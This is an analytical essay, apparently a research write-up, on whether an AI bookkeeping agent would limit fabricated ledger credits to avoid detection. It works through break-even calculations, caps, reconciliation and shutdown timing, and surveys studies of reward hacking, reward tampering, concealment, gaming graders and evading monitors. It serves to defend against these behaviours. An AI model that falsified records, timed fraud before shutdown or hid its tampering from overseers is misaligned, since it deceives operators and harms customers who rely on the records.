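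| What the agent counts | $1 million for ten years | $1 billion for one day | Better for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest balance ever reached | $1 million | $1 billion | Brief balance |
| Balance at the end of year ten | $1 million | $0 | Quiet balance |
| Sum of daily balances | $3.65 billion | $1 billion | Quiet balance |
| Sum of daily balances, with each day counting 1% less than the day before | $100 million | $1 billion | Brief balance |
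| Days in operation | 3,650 | 1 | Quiet balance |

These figures, like the break-even amounts below, are calculations for a hypothetical agent and don't come from experiments.

### Scores that reward a peak

Reinforcement learning usually adds up an agent's rewards over time. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) lists three forms of this sum: the total over an episode (one complete run of a task); a discounted sum, in which later rewards count for less; and a long-run average. If an operator scored an agent on its average balance over an unlimited period, a balance of any size that lasted one day would add nothing to the score.

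Some researchers reward the peak instead. *Maximum Reward Formulation In Reinforcement Learning* (2020) argues for this in drug design, where an agent may find an excellent molecule midway through an episode. Methods that optimise total or final reward can fail to look for such a molecule. In *To the Max* (2024), Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt found that rewarding the maximum also had benefits over standard training in two goal-reaching tasks for simulated robots.

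In a ledger, an agent with the same objective would have no reason to hide, and faster checks would not deter it, because a later correction does not lower the peak balance. The operator would have to cap the balance or count only balances that staff have verified.

*Recursive Reward Aggregation* (2025) shows how to train agents on other summaries of their rewards, including the Sharpe ratio, which divides an average return by its variability. If an operator applied that ratio to daily balances, one large balance in *n* days, with nothing on the others, would score only about 1/√*n*. The size of the balance would not matter, because a bigger peak raises the average and the variability in the same proportion. A steady false balance would score far higher than a brief peak.

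If the score is the balance on a set date, a false credit only has to last until then, so the operator should reconcile the ledger as it stood at that moment before accepting the score. An agent that wants only to stay in operation might write false credits if a poor balance would get it replaced, as losses would for FinBot-7, but only enough to avoid replacement.

### Corrections that change past balances

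Accountants can remove a false credit by posting a reversing entry, which lowers the balance from that day on and leaves the earlier figures unchanged. They can also restate the earlier balances to show what they should have been. If the operator calculates the score from restated balances, a brief false balance is worth nothing, even to an agent that counts its highest balance. Only credits that nobody ever discovers add to the score, so the stealth limit again caps what the agent can gain.

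Restating the balances works only if the operator does it before settling the score. If the operator settles the score on Friday and a reconciliation finds the false credit on Monday, the agent has already got what it wanted. The operator should therefore wait longer than the detection lag before settling. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends a similar delay when people pay AIs for work that is hard to evaluate, such as research on AI alignment. Delayed payments have to be larger, since an AI that would accept about $394 today and discounts future payments by 10% a year would require about $633 in five years. If developers use the score to train the agent, correcting the database also doesn't undo changes that the false score has already made to the agent.

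An operator who rewards each day's change in the balance gets some of this protection without restating anything. The agent gains $1 billion on the day it writes the credit and loses $1 billion on the day accountants remove it. But if the operator stops scoring the agent as soon as somebody discovers the fraud, the loss never enters the score. Discounting also weakens the protection. If each day counts 1% less than the day before, a reversal one day later takes back only $990 million, and the agent keeps $10 million. This gain grows in proportion to the false credit.

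### Break-even for a sum over time

Suppose the operator adds up each day's recorded balance and doesn't restate it later. The natural unit is then the dollar-day, one dollar on the ledger for one day. An agent that keeps a quiet balance *q* for a horizon of *H* days collects *qH* dollar-days. If it writes a large balance *L* that lasts for a detection lag of *d* days and then loses its access, it collects *Ld*. The two are equal when

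*L* = *qH*/*d*

For $1 million over ten years, or 3,650 days, the break-even depends on the lag as follows.

| Detection lag | Large balance that equals $1 million for ten years |
|---|---|
| One day | $3.65 billion |
| One hour | $87.6 billion |
| Five minutes | $1.05 trillion |

Citigroup's $81 trillion would have exceeded all of these. In 90 minutes it accumulated as many dollar-days as $1 million would in almost 13,900 years.

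Faster checks raise the break-even amount, but the agent can write a larger number with no extra effort. If the ledger stores amounts as whole cents in a signed 64-bit field, a common format for large whole numbers, it can hold a balance of up to about $92 quadrillion. Staff would have to remove that balance within about three milliseconds to make it worth less than a $1 million balance that lasts ten years.

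A cap works much better. In the hypothetical payments company, an agent with one account can add at most $4.99 million before it reaches the $5 million cap. Holding that amount for one day is worth about as much as holding $1 million for five days, so an agent with years ahead of it does better by staying undetected. The cap has to apply to the total of everything the agent's score counts. If it applied only to each account, and accounts averaged $10,000, an agent could pass the one-day break-even of $3.65 billion by filling 732 accounts to the cap. It could pass the five-minute break-even by filling about 211,000, a fifth of the company's accounts. An aggregate cap of $5 million would prevent both.

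Stricter checks on small balances can make a large one more attractive. If the company cuts its reconciliation tolerance from $1 million to $10,000, the agent can hide only a hundredth as much, and the one-day break-even falls from $3.65 billion to $36.5 million. Random audits have the same effect. If an auditor has a 1% chance each day of finding the hidden $1 million, that balance lasts about 100 days on average, and $100 million for one day is worth as much. A company that lowers its tolerance or adds random audits should therefore also have a cap in place, but this is not a reason to keep a loose tolerance or audit less.

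The formula also assumes that the agent loses its access once the fabricated balance is discovered. If accountants only reverse the credit, the agent can write $1 billion, lose it the next day and then go back to hiding $1 million. It gives up almost nothing by being caught, so any balance well above $1 million is worth writing.

### Discounting later balances

Many agents discount the future, either because their developers trained them that way or because they expect that something might cut their run short. Let *β* be the weight of a balance at the next check relative to the same balance now. A quiet balance *b* that lasts indefinitely is worth

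*b* + *βb* + *β*²*b* + … = *b*/(1 − *β*)

A large balance that lasts for only one check counts once, at full weight, so it is worth more than a quiet balance *b* if it exceeds *b*/(1 − *β*). If the quiet balance is $1 million and *β* is 0.99, the large one must exceed $100 million. For an agent that checks daily and discounts by 10% a year, *β* is about 0.9997 and the threshold rises to $3.83 billion. The $4.99 million that fits under the single-account cap is worth more only if *β* is below about 0.8, meaning that the agent discounts a balance by more than a fifth with each check.

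Whether more frequent checks help depends on how the developers set *β*. If the agent discounts by calendar time at 10% a year, moving from daily to five-minute checks raises the threshold from $3.83 billion to about $1.1 trillion. But if the developers fix *β* at 0.99 per step and treat each check as a step, the threshold stays at $100 million, because the agent then discounts the future 288 times as fast, which cancels the effect of checking 288 times as often.

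If each check has a chance *h* of finding the quiet balance, the threshold falls to *b*/(1 − *β*(1 − *h*)), as it would with heavier discounting. For the agent that discounts by 10% a year, a 1% daily chance of discovery lowers the threshold from $3.83 billion to about $97 million.

### Diminishing returns

So far, the agent has valued the billionth dollar as much as the first. If each extra dollar adds less than the one before, a huge balance makes poor use of the little time it lasts. A simple way to model this is to value each day's false balance *F* at ln(1 + *F*/*A*), where *A* is the genuine money in the account. The large balance then has to exceed

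*A*[(1 + *b*/*A*)^(1/(1 − *β*)) − 1]

The table compares the thresholds for a quiet balance of $1 million in an account with $10,000 of genuine money.

| *β* per check | Threshold if every dollar counts equally | Threshold with logarithmic value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $2 million | $102 million |
| 0.8 | $5 million | $105 trillion |
| 0.9 | $10 million | $1.1 × 10^24 |
| 0.99 | $100 million | About 10^204 dollars |

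Without discounting, a balance held for one day would need more than 7,300 digits to be worth as much as $1 million held for ten years. A 64-bit field can hold up to $92 quadrillion, and one day at that balance would be worth only about six and a half days at $1 million.

This holds only if returns diminish for each day's balance separately. If the agent instead takes the logarithm of its total dollar-days, or of its highest balance, the larger figure still has the larger logarithm, so the agent makes the same choice as before when both outcomes are certain.

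Forethought proposes training AIs to have diminishing returns in resources such as money and computing power, so that misaligned AIs would accept small, reliable payments instead of gambling on a takeover. It recommends a function called constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA:

*u*(*w*) = 1 − e^(−*αw*)

Here *w* is the AI's wealth in dollars, and a larger *α* makes the AI more cautious. The value never exceeds 1, however large *w* becomes. With *α* at 0.01, an AI would prefer a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of controlling the universe's resources. Forethought also considers an *α* of 0.000001, which makes an AI almost risk-neutral when $1,000 is at stake but still very cautious when the stakes are enormous.

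If an agent valued each day's false balance by the less cautious function, $1 million would be worth 0.63 and no amount could be worth more than 1. Even an unlimited balance for one day would therefore be worth less than two days of the quiet $1 million balance. The limit also matters to an agent that counts only its highest balance, if a control might block the large entry. Suppose the agent can have either $1 million for certain or an even chance of a larger amount and otherwise nothing. An agent that values every dollar equally would take the gamble for any amount above $2 million. An agent using the less cautious function would never take it, because the gamble is worth at most 0.5, compared with 0.63 for the certain $1 million.

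Caution about large sums doesn't prevent small false credits, and too much caution can encourage them. Forethought gives the example of an AI that can either cooperate for a 51% chance of being paid $394 or try to steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. The AI cooperates at an *α* of 0.01, but Forethought's formula implies that a more risk-averse AI, with an *α* above about 0.07, would try to steal the $10. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) includes a test set for excessive caution as well as tests at medium, high and astronomical stakes.

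Applying the proposal to a balance maximiser is an inference that may not hold. Forethought wants AIs to be cautious about resources they can use, and it advises against relying on caution about points, because an AI may also care about something else without limit. A recorded balance that nobody can spend is more like points than money, so an agent trained to be cautious with real payments might still be just as eager to increase the number in the ledger. Forethought acknowledges that caution learned with small sums may not extend to astronomical ones, although it reports early experiments in which much of it did.

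### A known end date

An agent that adds up its balances and knows when its run will end can combine the two strategies. It can keep the quiet balance until the last check that matters, then write the large one once discovery can no longer reduce its total. Under the single-account cap, that gives it 3,649 days at $1 million and one day at $4.99 million, which is more than either strategy alone would give.

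A long clean record is therefore weak evidence of how the agent will behave on the last day. Diminishing returns don't remove the incentive to inflate the balance that day, because the agent has no future balance to protect and a higher figure is still slightly better. If the value function has a strict upper limit, though, the gain may be so small that any downside outweighs it.

The end could be a shutdown, the close of a quarter, the expiry of a contract or a score reset by the operator. News that shortens the agent's expected run has a similar effect. If the company announces that it will replace the agent, or the agent learns that an auditor has selected its account, the quiet balance loses most of its future value. The company should withdraw the agent's write access before making such an announcement and reconcile the ledger once more before settling the final score.

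Keeping the end date secret stops the agent from timing the jump, but it also lowers the value of staying undetected. If the run has a 1% chance of ending each day, the agent expects about 100 more days, so holding $100 million for one day is worth as much as holding $1 million undetected until the run ends. An agent certain of ten more years would need a one-day balance of $3.65 billion to match the same $1 million. The $5 million cap rules out both balances, so a secret end date works well with a cap.

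### Actions, episodes and lasting influence

Operators rarely know what a trained agent counts. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes several unintended goals that training might produce. The essay presents them as idealised cases whose boundaries blur in practice, and it supports them more with arguments about training than with experiments. They are useful here because they differ in how far ahead the agent looks.

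An agent may seek reward on the current episode, which Redwood Research defines as the set of actions that share a reward. An episode can be shorter or longer than a single conversation or task. If the operator calculates the reward before the next reconciliation, the reconciliation's findings don't affect the reward this agent seeks. Redwood Research writes that, before developers have trained it against attempts they have observed, this kind of agent "might not care very much about the possibility of getting caught" after it has rewarded itself. If one episode covers a whole year of bookkeeping, the discovery happens within the episode, and the break-even formulas apply with a one-year horizon.

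Another possibility is that the agent seeks the highest return on each single action, where the return is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow it:

*G*ₜ = *r*ₜ + *γr*ₜ₊₁ + *γ*²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …

When developers give one reward at the end of an episode, as is standard with language models, this agent behaves like one that seeks reward on the episode. The two agents can behave differently when rewards arrive during the episode. If the reward after each entry is the current balance and *γ* is close to zero, the agent will write the largest credit it can, since a reversal several steps later hardly affects the return. If *γ* is close to 1, the later loss counts almost in full.

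An agent may instead want to keep influencing the AI's behavior after deployment. Redwood Research expects such an agent to give up immediate reward if that helps it avoid removal. In a ledger, it would probably keep its false credits very small or write none while anyone could still replace it, so its record would look as clean as an honest agent's.

Redwood Research suggests telling these agents apart with honest tests, in which developers truthfully offer an AI full control of its training in an isolated container and see whether it sets its own reward to the maximum. A company could adapt this by giving an agent an isolated copy of the ledger and truthfully telling it that any balance it records there will count. An agent that seeks reward on the episode should record an enormous balance if it believes the offer, while one that seeks lasting influence would hold back. If developers then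 train the agent against the behavior the test revealed, it may simply learn to distrust such offers.

A related problem is that if a company replaces every agent caught with a large balance, it removes the agents that don't mind detection and keeps the ones that write smaller credits or wait. Redwood Research makes this argument about AIs in general, warning that selecting against visible misbehaviour may leave developers with AIs whose misbehaviour is harder to notice.

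Training may also limit how much an agent cares about enormous rewards. Many methods restrict how far a single update can change the agent's behaviour, usually to about 20% according to Redwood Research, so beyond some point a higher return brings no more reinforcement. An agent trained this way might value returns only up to a limit, much like Forethought's cautious AI, and would then have little reason to want a trillion-dollar balance.

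### Agents that are neutral about shutdown

The main penalty in the calculations above is cutting off or shutting down the agent. Some researchers are trying to build agents that won't resist shutdown because it is not a penalty for them. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) train agents to have no preference between runs of different lengths, but to prefer better results among runs of the same length.

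In their experiments, reinforcement-learning agents collect coins in small grids of up to five by five cells. Pressing a button delays shutdown and often gives access to more valuable coins. The agent repeats the same grid many times without remembering which run length it chose before. The reward for a coin of value *c* is

*λ*^(*a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*

where *λ* is between 0 and 1, *i* is the number of the current attempt, *a* is how often the agent has already chosen this run length, *k* is the number of possible lengths, and *m* is the most the agent could collect in a run of this length. With *λ* at 0.9 and two possible lengths, an agent that chose the short run in its first two attempts gets 0.9 times the basic reward for choosing it a third time, but 1.11 times for the long one. The best policy is to pick each length equally often, at random, and then collect as much as that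 length allows.

On grids they had not seen in training, the agents scored about 0.75 out of 1 for both neutrality between lengths and the share of available coins they collected. A language model given a written version of the choice scored 0.96 and 1.0. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) calls the grid results near-optimal, which seems too strong for scores of about 0.75.

Cullen and colleagues explain that, under further conditions, such an agent acts as if it could not affect when it will be shut down. It works out how well an action would turn out for each possible run length, then adds up the results without weighting them by the probability of each length. Cullen and colleagues don't discuss ledgers, so what follows is an inference from that rule.

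Suppose a run can last one day or 100 days. The probability that the company shuts the agent down after one day is 1% if the agent records a false balance of $1 million, and 99% if it records $5 million. The table gives the totals in millions of dollar-days for an agent that gives both run lengths equal importance.

| Agent's choice | Total if the run lasts 1 day | Total if it lasts 100 days | Neutral agent's score | Ordinary expected total |
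|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hides $1 million | 1 | 100 | 101 | 99 |
| Writes $5 million, which stays as long as the agent runs | 5 | 500 | 505 | 10 |
| Writes $5 million, which accountants always remove after one day | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

An ordinary agent that maximises its expected total hides the $1 million in every case, because otherwise it would probably be shut down and lose the remaining 99 days. The neutral agent ignores the probability of shutdown and writes the $5 million if the credit would last as long as the run does. It hides the $1 million only if accountants would remove the larger credit even in a long run.

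Reversing a false credit doesn't deter the neutral agent if the company always shuts the agent down at the same moment. Every run that lasts 100 days is then one in which nobody found the credit, so the agent's calculation matches the second row. The company could change this by reversing the credit at once but letting the agent keep running without write access, so that the loss also shows up in long runs. It could also base the score on the balance at a later date, whether or not the agent is still running.

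Cullen and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that neutral agents would let people shut them down, so a company that found a fabricated $5 million credit could stop the agent and retrain it. Accepting a large false balance in exchange for that chance makes sense only if the balance does little damage in the hours before anyone finds it. That depends on whether customers, lenders or other software act on the figure in the meantime.

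## Judging whether current AI systems restrain what they fabricate

The damage a false balance can do before anyone finds it depends partly on how large the agent makes it. Calculations can only show what a hypothetical agent would do under a given objective, so judging real AI models requires observing how they behave. The relevant evidence is whether models pursue a balance or score they can see, and whether they ever tone down a false result to make it plausible.

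### Pursuing a displayed balance

In *Greed Is Learned*, Che and Wu (2026) trained language models in MoneyWorld, a synthetic environment where a dashboard can show a model what earns it money. The trained models neglected the real task to pursue the displayed payoff, even in kinds of work they had not seen in training. When the researchers rewrote the dashboard, the models followed the new version. Models that had never seen the dashboard stayed honest.

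An AI-generated podcast, *Why Letting an AI Watch Its Own Scoreboard Can Quietly Overwrite Its Safety* (2026), describes the experiments in more detail. A language model wrote the script, so the design and figures in the next four paragraphs are less certain than Che and Wu's own summary.

In each scenario, the model chooses from a list of workplace actions. Every action has a money value, which the training rewards, and a quality value, which the researchers only measure. In one version of MoneyWorld, the descriptions make it obvious which action pays best. Che and Wu trained some models with a visible dashboard, some with a hidden one, and others with one that showed random information. All of them favored the actions that paid more, and the average quality of their choices fell from about 8.5 to 3. Editing the displayed balance afterwards did not change what they chose.

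In another version, the kind of action that earns the highest reward changes from one scenario to the next, and only the dashboard shows which kind that is. The matching action earns a reward of about 14, an honest action about 4, and a blind guess less than 3 on average, so a model can beat the honest reward only by reading the dashboard. Models trained with a visible dashboard chose the matching action in 97% to 100% of new cases, but the share dropped to about 10% when the researchers hid the dashboard. Models trained with a hidden or random dashboard stayed honest throughout.

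The habit also carried over to safety decisions, such as whether to send a healthcare case for review, although the training had covered only ordinary money tasks. The models took the unsafe action every time the dashboard showed that it would be rewarded. They always chose the safe action when the dashboard was hidden, but the unsafe choices returned as soon as the researchers restored it, so hiding it had not removed the habit.

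The near-perfect rates come from an unrealistic training method that scored the model on every action on the menu, including those it didn't choose. When the model learned only from the action it took, the rate on new kinds of non-safety work was roughly 77% to 83%. The models also made single multiple-choice decisions, whereas an agent working in a ledger acts over many steps.

MoneyWorld is good evidence that training can make a model pursue a displayed number. It cannot show how large a number the model would fabricate, because each action pays a fixed amount and the model can't write to the dashboard. The version with obvious payoffs may resemble a ledger more closely, because an agent with write access knows, even without a display, that a credit raises the balance. Hiding the balance might therefore not remove the incentive.

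### Following the grader

Developers usually train a model with a grader, a program or second model that scores its output. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) measured how far models from OpenAI and other developers follow what they believe the grader rewards, even against the wishes of users or the developer. The researchers, from OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research, trained two copies of each model on invented articles and textbooks that described opposite grader preferences, because a model may distrust a direct statement of what the grader prefers.

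One copy learned, for example, that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing a list in the programming language Python, while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. The other copy learned the reverse. If *f* is the use of list comprehensions, *G* the grader and *D* the developer, the measure is

grader gap = rate of *f* when *G* prefers *f* and *D* does not − rate of *f* when *D* prefers *f* and *G* does not

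If the first copy used list comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that obeyed the developer would have a negative gap.

Højmark and colleagues applied this measure to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. The gap tended to grow as the run went on, while gaps between authorities other than the grader stayed near zero. To check the measure, they tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed much less in a second model trained to cheat, based on Kimi K2.5, which matched Redwood Research's view that this model had picked up the cheating habit less strongly.

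In one of the researchers' honesty tests, the model suffers bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator. The researchers had taught one copy of the model that the grader rewards completing the task at any cost, and the other that it rewards honesty. This made little difference to the copies' honesty early in the training run, but a large difference late in the run.

A model like the late version might keep an honest ledger as long as it believed that reconciliation affected its score, then start writing false credits if it came to believe otherwise. Højmark and colleagues raise the same concern about honesty that depends on grading. Their definition covers both models that value the grader's approval for its own sake and models that seek approval to protect some other goal. A large gap alone therefore isn't enough to tell whether a model would write a huge balance at once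 or keep its record clean, like Redwood Research's influence-seeking agent. The o3 versions were also intermediate, and the released model had further training.

### Earning profits and recording sales

Harvard Business School's Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung gave 20 commercial models a simulated vending-machine business to run for a year. They told the models to maximise profits and neither encouraged nor prohibited misconduct. According to Harvard's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble*, the models refused refunds by calling defects normal variation, invented company policies to avoid accepting returns, and agreed on prices with competitors. Because the simulation charged them for computing, some stopped considering most refund requests.

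In Harvard's examples, the agents raised their profits at the expense of customers and competitors, and none wrote a false entry in the accounts. The study therefore shows how models may behave when they have to earn money. Their habit of saving effort is still relevant, because entering a false credit takes even less effort than refusing a refund.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) includes a test closer to bookkeeping, one of eight in the paper. A model records confirmed sales from its email on the last day of a quarter. The valid sales aren't enough to reach its quota, but the emails also mention invalid ones, such as a colleague's sale or one with too large a discount. The researchers count the model as cheating if its recorded total reaches the quota.

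All the leading models tested cheated at least some of the time in most of the eight tests, and the sales test had one of the three highest average cheating rates. Grok 4 cheated most overall, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 cheated least. Developers have since released newer models, which may behave differently. In four pairs of open models, reinforcement learning that taught a model to reason step by step increased the cheating rate by 32% to 170%. Explicit instructions not to exploit the test reduced cheating substantially but didn't eliminate it.

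A quota rewards a model for falsifying just enough sales to meet it. The test records whether a model passes the quota, so it doesn't distinguish a model that would stop there from one that would record a billion dollars if every extra dollar counted. The test also includes no later reconciliation that could remove an invalid sale. A model that logged invalid sales would have shown that it was willing to inflate a business record, but it would have had no reason to weigh the size of the total against the risk of discovery.

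In another of the tests, the model has to save answers to a set of tasks, but the file describing one of them is empty. The prompt explains that a program will loosely check that every task has an answer in the right format. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the program, saw that it checked only the format, and invented a summary of an article that did not exist. The summary fit the check, much as a false credit might stay just within a reconciliation tolerance. But the model didn't have to give up any score to make it fit, because a summary in the right format already earned a high one.

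### An answer that should not be too accurate

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company released only to selected partners, describes a clearer case of restraint. An earlier internal version accidentally obtained the exact answer to a question that called for a numerical estimate, using an explicitly prohibited method. It should have reported this and declined to answer, but it tried to solve the question independently and reasoned that the answer it submitted must not be too accurate.

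An exact answer to an estimation question looks suspicious, as $1 billion in an ordinary customer's account would. This version of the model evidently considered how plausible its answer would look and was willing to submit a worse one for that reason. But unlike accuracy, a balance may have no maximum, so we can't tell from this case how many dollars a model would give up to avoid suspicion.

Anthropic groups this case with other attempts to conceal rule violations, which it saw in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions during internal testing. Using automated monitoring, it found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts from its programming tool, Claude Code. It found no clear case in the final version of the model. Anthropic cautions that the rate may be higher in settings where a model has more opportunities to cover something up.

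That caution is important for ledgers because the rates include all interactions, and in most of them there was probably nothing to cover up. An accountant needs to know how often an agent that has already written a false credit would disguise it, and that share could be large even if cover-ups are very rare overall. Even an overall rate of one in a million would mean about one cover-up a day if the hypothetical payments company ran a separate agent session for each of its million daily entries, although a rate measured in programming may not apply to bookkeeping.

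Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, would be another form of restraint. Anthropic's automated monitoring of internal use detected no sandbagging. It did detect attempts to get around restrictions in less than 0.01% of the model's responses. None of these attempts was subtle, but this is weak evidence that no subtle attempts occurred, because monitoring is more likely to detect obvious ones.

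The estimate itself might have looked ordinary. The motive appears in the model's written reasoning, which an accountant who sees only the ledger would not have. Even the written reasoning may not reveal a motive. In a few training episodes, Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity showed it considering how a grader would score its work, although its written reasoning did not mention this. In one of them, it considered how to keep the grader from noticing certain actions.

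The same model sometimes gave itself access its developers had not intended. Anthropic's automated review flagged such behaviour in about 0.2% of training episodes, and instructions to avoid it did not always work. The maximum balances calculated earlier for caps and reconciliations apply only if the agent cannot change the thresholds or the bank statements. A company should therefore prevent such changes through permissions it has tested, rather than rely on instructions to the agent.

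### Cheating in plain view

In June 2026, by contrast, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated on software tasks. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same evaluation software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR was using the tasks to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs.

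The estimate depended almost entirely on what METR did with the cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Counting the false successes as real would have made the score more than 20 times as high as counting them as failures, and would have put it well beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. The model seems to have made little effort to keep its overall result believable, but it was working on separate tasks and may not have known how METR would combine them, so it did not choose the total.

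METR finds it reassuring in one respect that this misconduct is overt, because if OpenAI can detect and report overt cheating, it would probably also detect more dangerous tendencies, such as systematically seeking power. METR credits OpenAI's monitoring of internal use, its willingness to share incidents, and its decision not to train the model against its written reasoning, since such training might teach the model to hide its intentions. METR says it could become more worried if future models showed far less misconduct, because they might have learned to evade detection.

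This reassurance has limits, because a model that cheats openly may also conceal misconduct. The incidents that OpenAI shared with METR included attempts to get another copy of the model to hide the evidence. A model might also be less careful in a test than in a company's ledger, where it could lose its access if discovered. METR's argument is more convincing as a warning about how to interpret an improvement.

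Suppose a company finds 20 false credits in one quarter and, after the developer retrains the agent, only two in the next. The agent may be writing a tenth as many, or the controls may be catching a tenth of the share they caught before. To help tell which, the company can have staff plant harmless, documented false credits without the agent's knowledge. If the controls still find nearly all of these, the agent is more likely to have improved, though its own false credits may be harder to find.

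### Tampering experiments since 2024

Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) reports an early test of whether a language model would alter its own reward. The researchers trained a model in a series of situations that rewarded increasingly serious dishonesty, from flattering a user's political views to marking unfinished tasks as complete. They then gave it access to a copy of its own training code, without training it to tamper with the reward. The model altered its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials (0.14%) and hid the change in seven of them. A model trained only to be helpful never tampered with its reward in 100,000 trials.

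In the case Anthropic illustrates, the model changed the code so that its reward was always a perfect 100, rather than a less suspicious score, and did not tell the user. An agent could likewise hide how it made a false credit without keeping the amount small, so concealment alone does not show that an agent limits the amount to avoid detection.

The 45 cases are now mainly of historical interest. The researchers had deliberately rewarded dishonesty, told the model that it was in training, and let it reason in a place it believed nobody would read. They made no claim about how the models of 2024 would behave in realistic use. Tampering is much more common when training rewards it directly. *Capability Oriented Training Induced Alignment Risk* describes four games with different loopholes, including one that allowed reward tampering, and reports that models consistently learned to exploit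 them.

In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a more recent survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Rogero (2026) concludes that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways, but he finds mixed evidence on whether they cheat more often. Two of the studies he cites found that they generally do, one with an exception for GPT models and the other with an exception for Claude models, while a third found that more capable models cheat less.

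Rogero also reports that agents often escalate when someone closes an easy route. After losing access to leaked answers, some looked for the test's source code or for copies elsewhere. A cap on one account might similarly lead an agent to look for other accounts or for a way to change the cap, although the survey doesn't cover ledgers. In a 2025 test by METR that Rogero reproduces, adding "Please do not cheat" to the prompt left the rate of cheating at 80%. When the prompt instead asked the model to use only the methods the designer intended, the rate was 95%. These results are less encouraging than those of Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, so a company would have to test such an instruction on its own agent.

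Cheating can also spread from one agent to another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), a single accepted cheat spread through teams of programming agents that seldom cheated when they worked alone. Most agents also copied a cheat that the shared record labelled as rejected. Claude Opus 5.5 was the least inclined to cheat. If agents that share a ledger behave the same way, they might copy a false credit even after accountants reverse it, because the original entry normally stays in the record. Each agent could then fabricate a modest amount while the total became large, which is another reason to cap the agents' combined total.

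### Testing restraint with a ledger

The experiments described above make it reasonable to expect that some agents would falsify a ledger if this raised their score. The Mythos Preview case shows that an agent may also adjust a false result to look plausible, so a company shouldn't count on every false balance being absurdly large. The results can't be used to estimate the balance a current model would choose, or the share of models that would keep it small, because none of the experiments had a model maximise an account balance with no upper limit and then measured how much it fabricated.

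A developer could measure this by varying the checks in the honest test described earlier, in which an agent works in an isolated copy of the ledger. Some runs would have a reconciliation tolerance of $10,000, some $1 million, and some no reconciliation. The developer would tell the agent truthfully what the checks are and when its score becomes final. If the agent's false credits stayed below $10,000 in the first group and grew to nearly $1 million in the second, the tolerance would be limiting the amount. If it wrote trillions in every group, the checks would not be restraining it. The developer should also compare runs scored before reconciliation with runs scored after it, because an agent that holds back only when it is scored afterward is responding to the score rather than to the prospect of being caught.

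For such a test, the developer would need about 73,000 runs to collect 100 false balances if the agent tampered as rarely as the model in the 2024 experiment. The agent would try to hide the tampering in only about 16 of those 100 cases. A few hundred runs might be enough for a model that cheats in most of them.

The agent may also suspect that the ledger is a test. Anthropic estimates that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests. An agent that suspects a test may behave better than it would with a real ledger, so a small false total, or none, would be weaker evidence of how it behaves at work than a very large false total would be.

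## Judging whether the need for concealment can replace the cash-out limit

A test on a copied ledger can show whether a particular agent holds back when the checks are strict. The cash-out limit doesn't depend on anyone holding back, because even a thief who doesn't mind going to prison needs a mule to forward the money and a bank that fails to reverse the transfer in time. The stealth limit doesn't depend on outside parties like these. It restrains the agent only if the company compares its ledger with a record the agent can't change, and the agent would lose something it wants if it were discovered.

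The table compares the two limits. The comparison is an inference from Florêncio and Herley's account of theft and the calculations for the hypothetical payments company.

| | Cash-out bottleneck | Stealth limit |
|---|---|---|
| What creates it | Mules, other banks and reversible transfers | The company's own checks |
| Effort needed to double the amount | About twice as many mules | Almost none |
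| Effect on someone who doesn't mind discovery | Still limits the amount | No limit |
| Effect of working in many ledgers | Thieves share the same supply of mules | Each ledger adds a limit of its own |
| Effect of a larger institution | Mules can carry no more than before | The tolerance usually grows |

### When concealment keeps the total small

In an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea (*Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*), the AI safety researcher Michael Cohen considers an agent that does nothing except set its own reward to the maximum. He thinks this is a poor strategy for an agent that wants high reward for as long as possible, because people would probably notice and shut it down. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) also points out that tampering could have negative consequences for an agent if its operators notice.

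The same reasoning applies to a false credit, because every reconciliation could expose it while it stays in the ledger. Suppose the payments company carries small differences forward, caps the agent's accounts at $5 million in total, and removes the agent's access if staff find a false credit. If the agent had years left to run, it would collect far more dollar-days by hiding $1 million than by holding $5 million for one day. An agent that maximizes the sum of its daily balances would therefore stay at $1 million, and the need for concealment would limit the false balance in place of the missing cash-out limit.

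It would probably use the whole $1 million, though. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) warned that an agent which finds an easy way to get high reward won't be inclined to stop. An accountant has to estimate tampering that has no recognisable effects, but Cohen pays little attention to it because he is concerned with agents that could take control away from people.

### Many ledgers and large institutions

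A limit of $1 million per ledger does not protect against an agent that works in many ledgers. If a software vendor supplied the same agent to 1,000 payment companies, each with a $1 million tolerance, the hidden total could reach $1 billion without exceeding the tolerance at any of them. The copies wouldn't have to coordinate, since each would only be raising its own score. Theft doesn't multiply this way, because thieves who break into more banks still compete for the same money mules.

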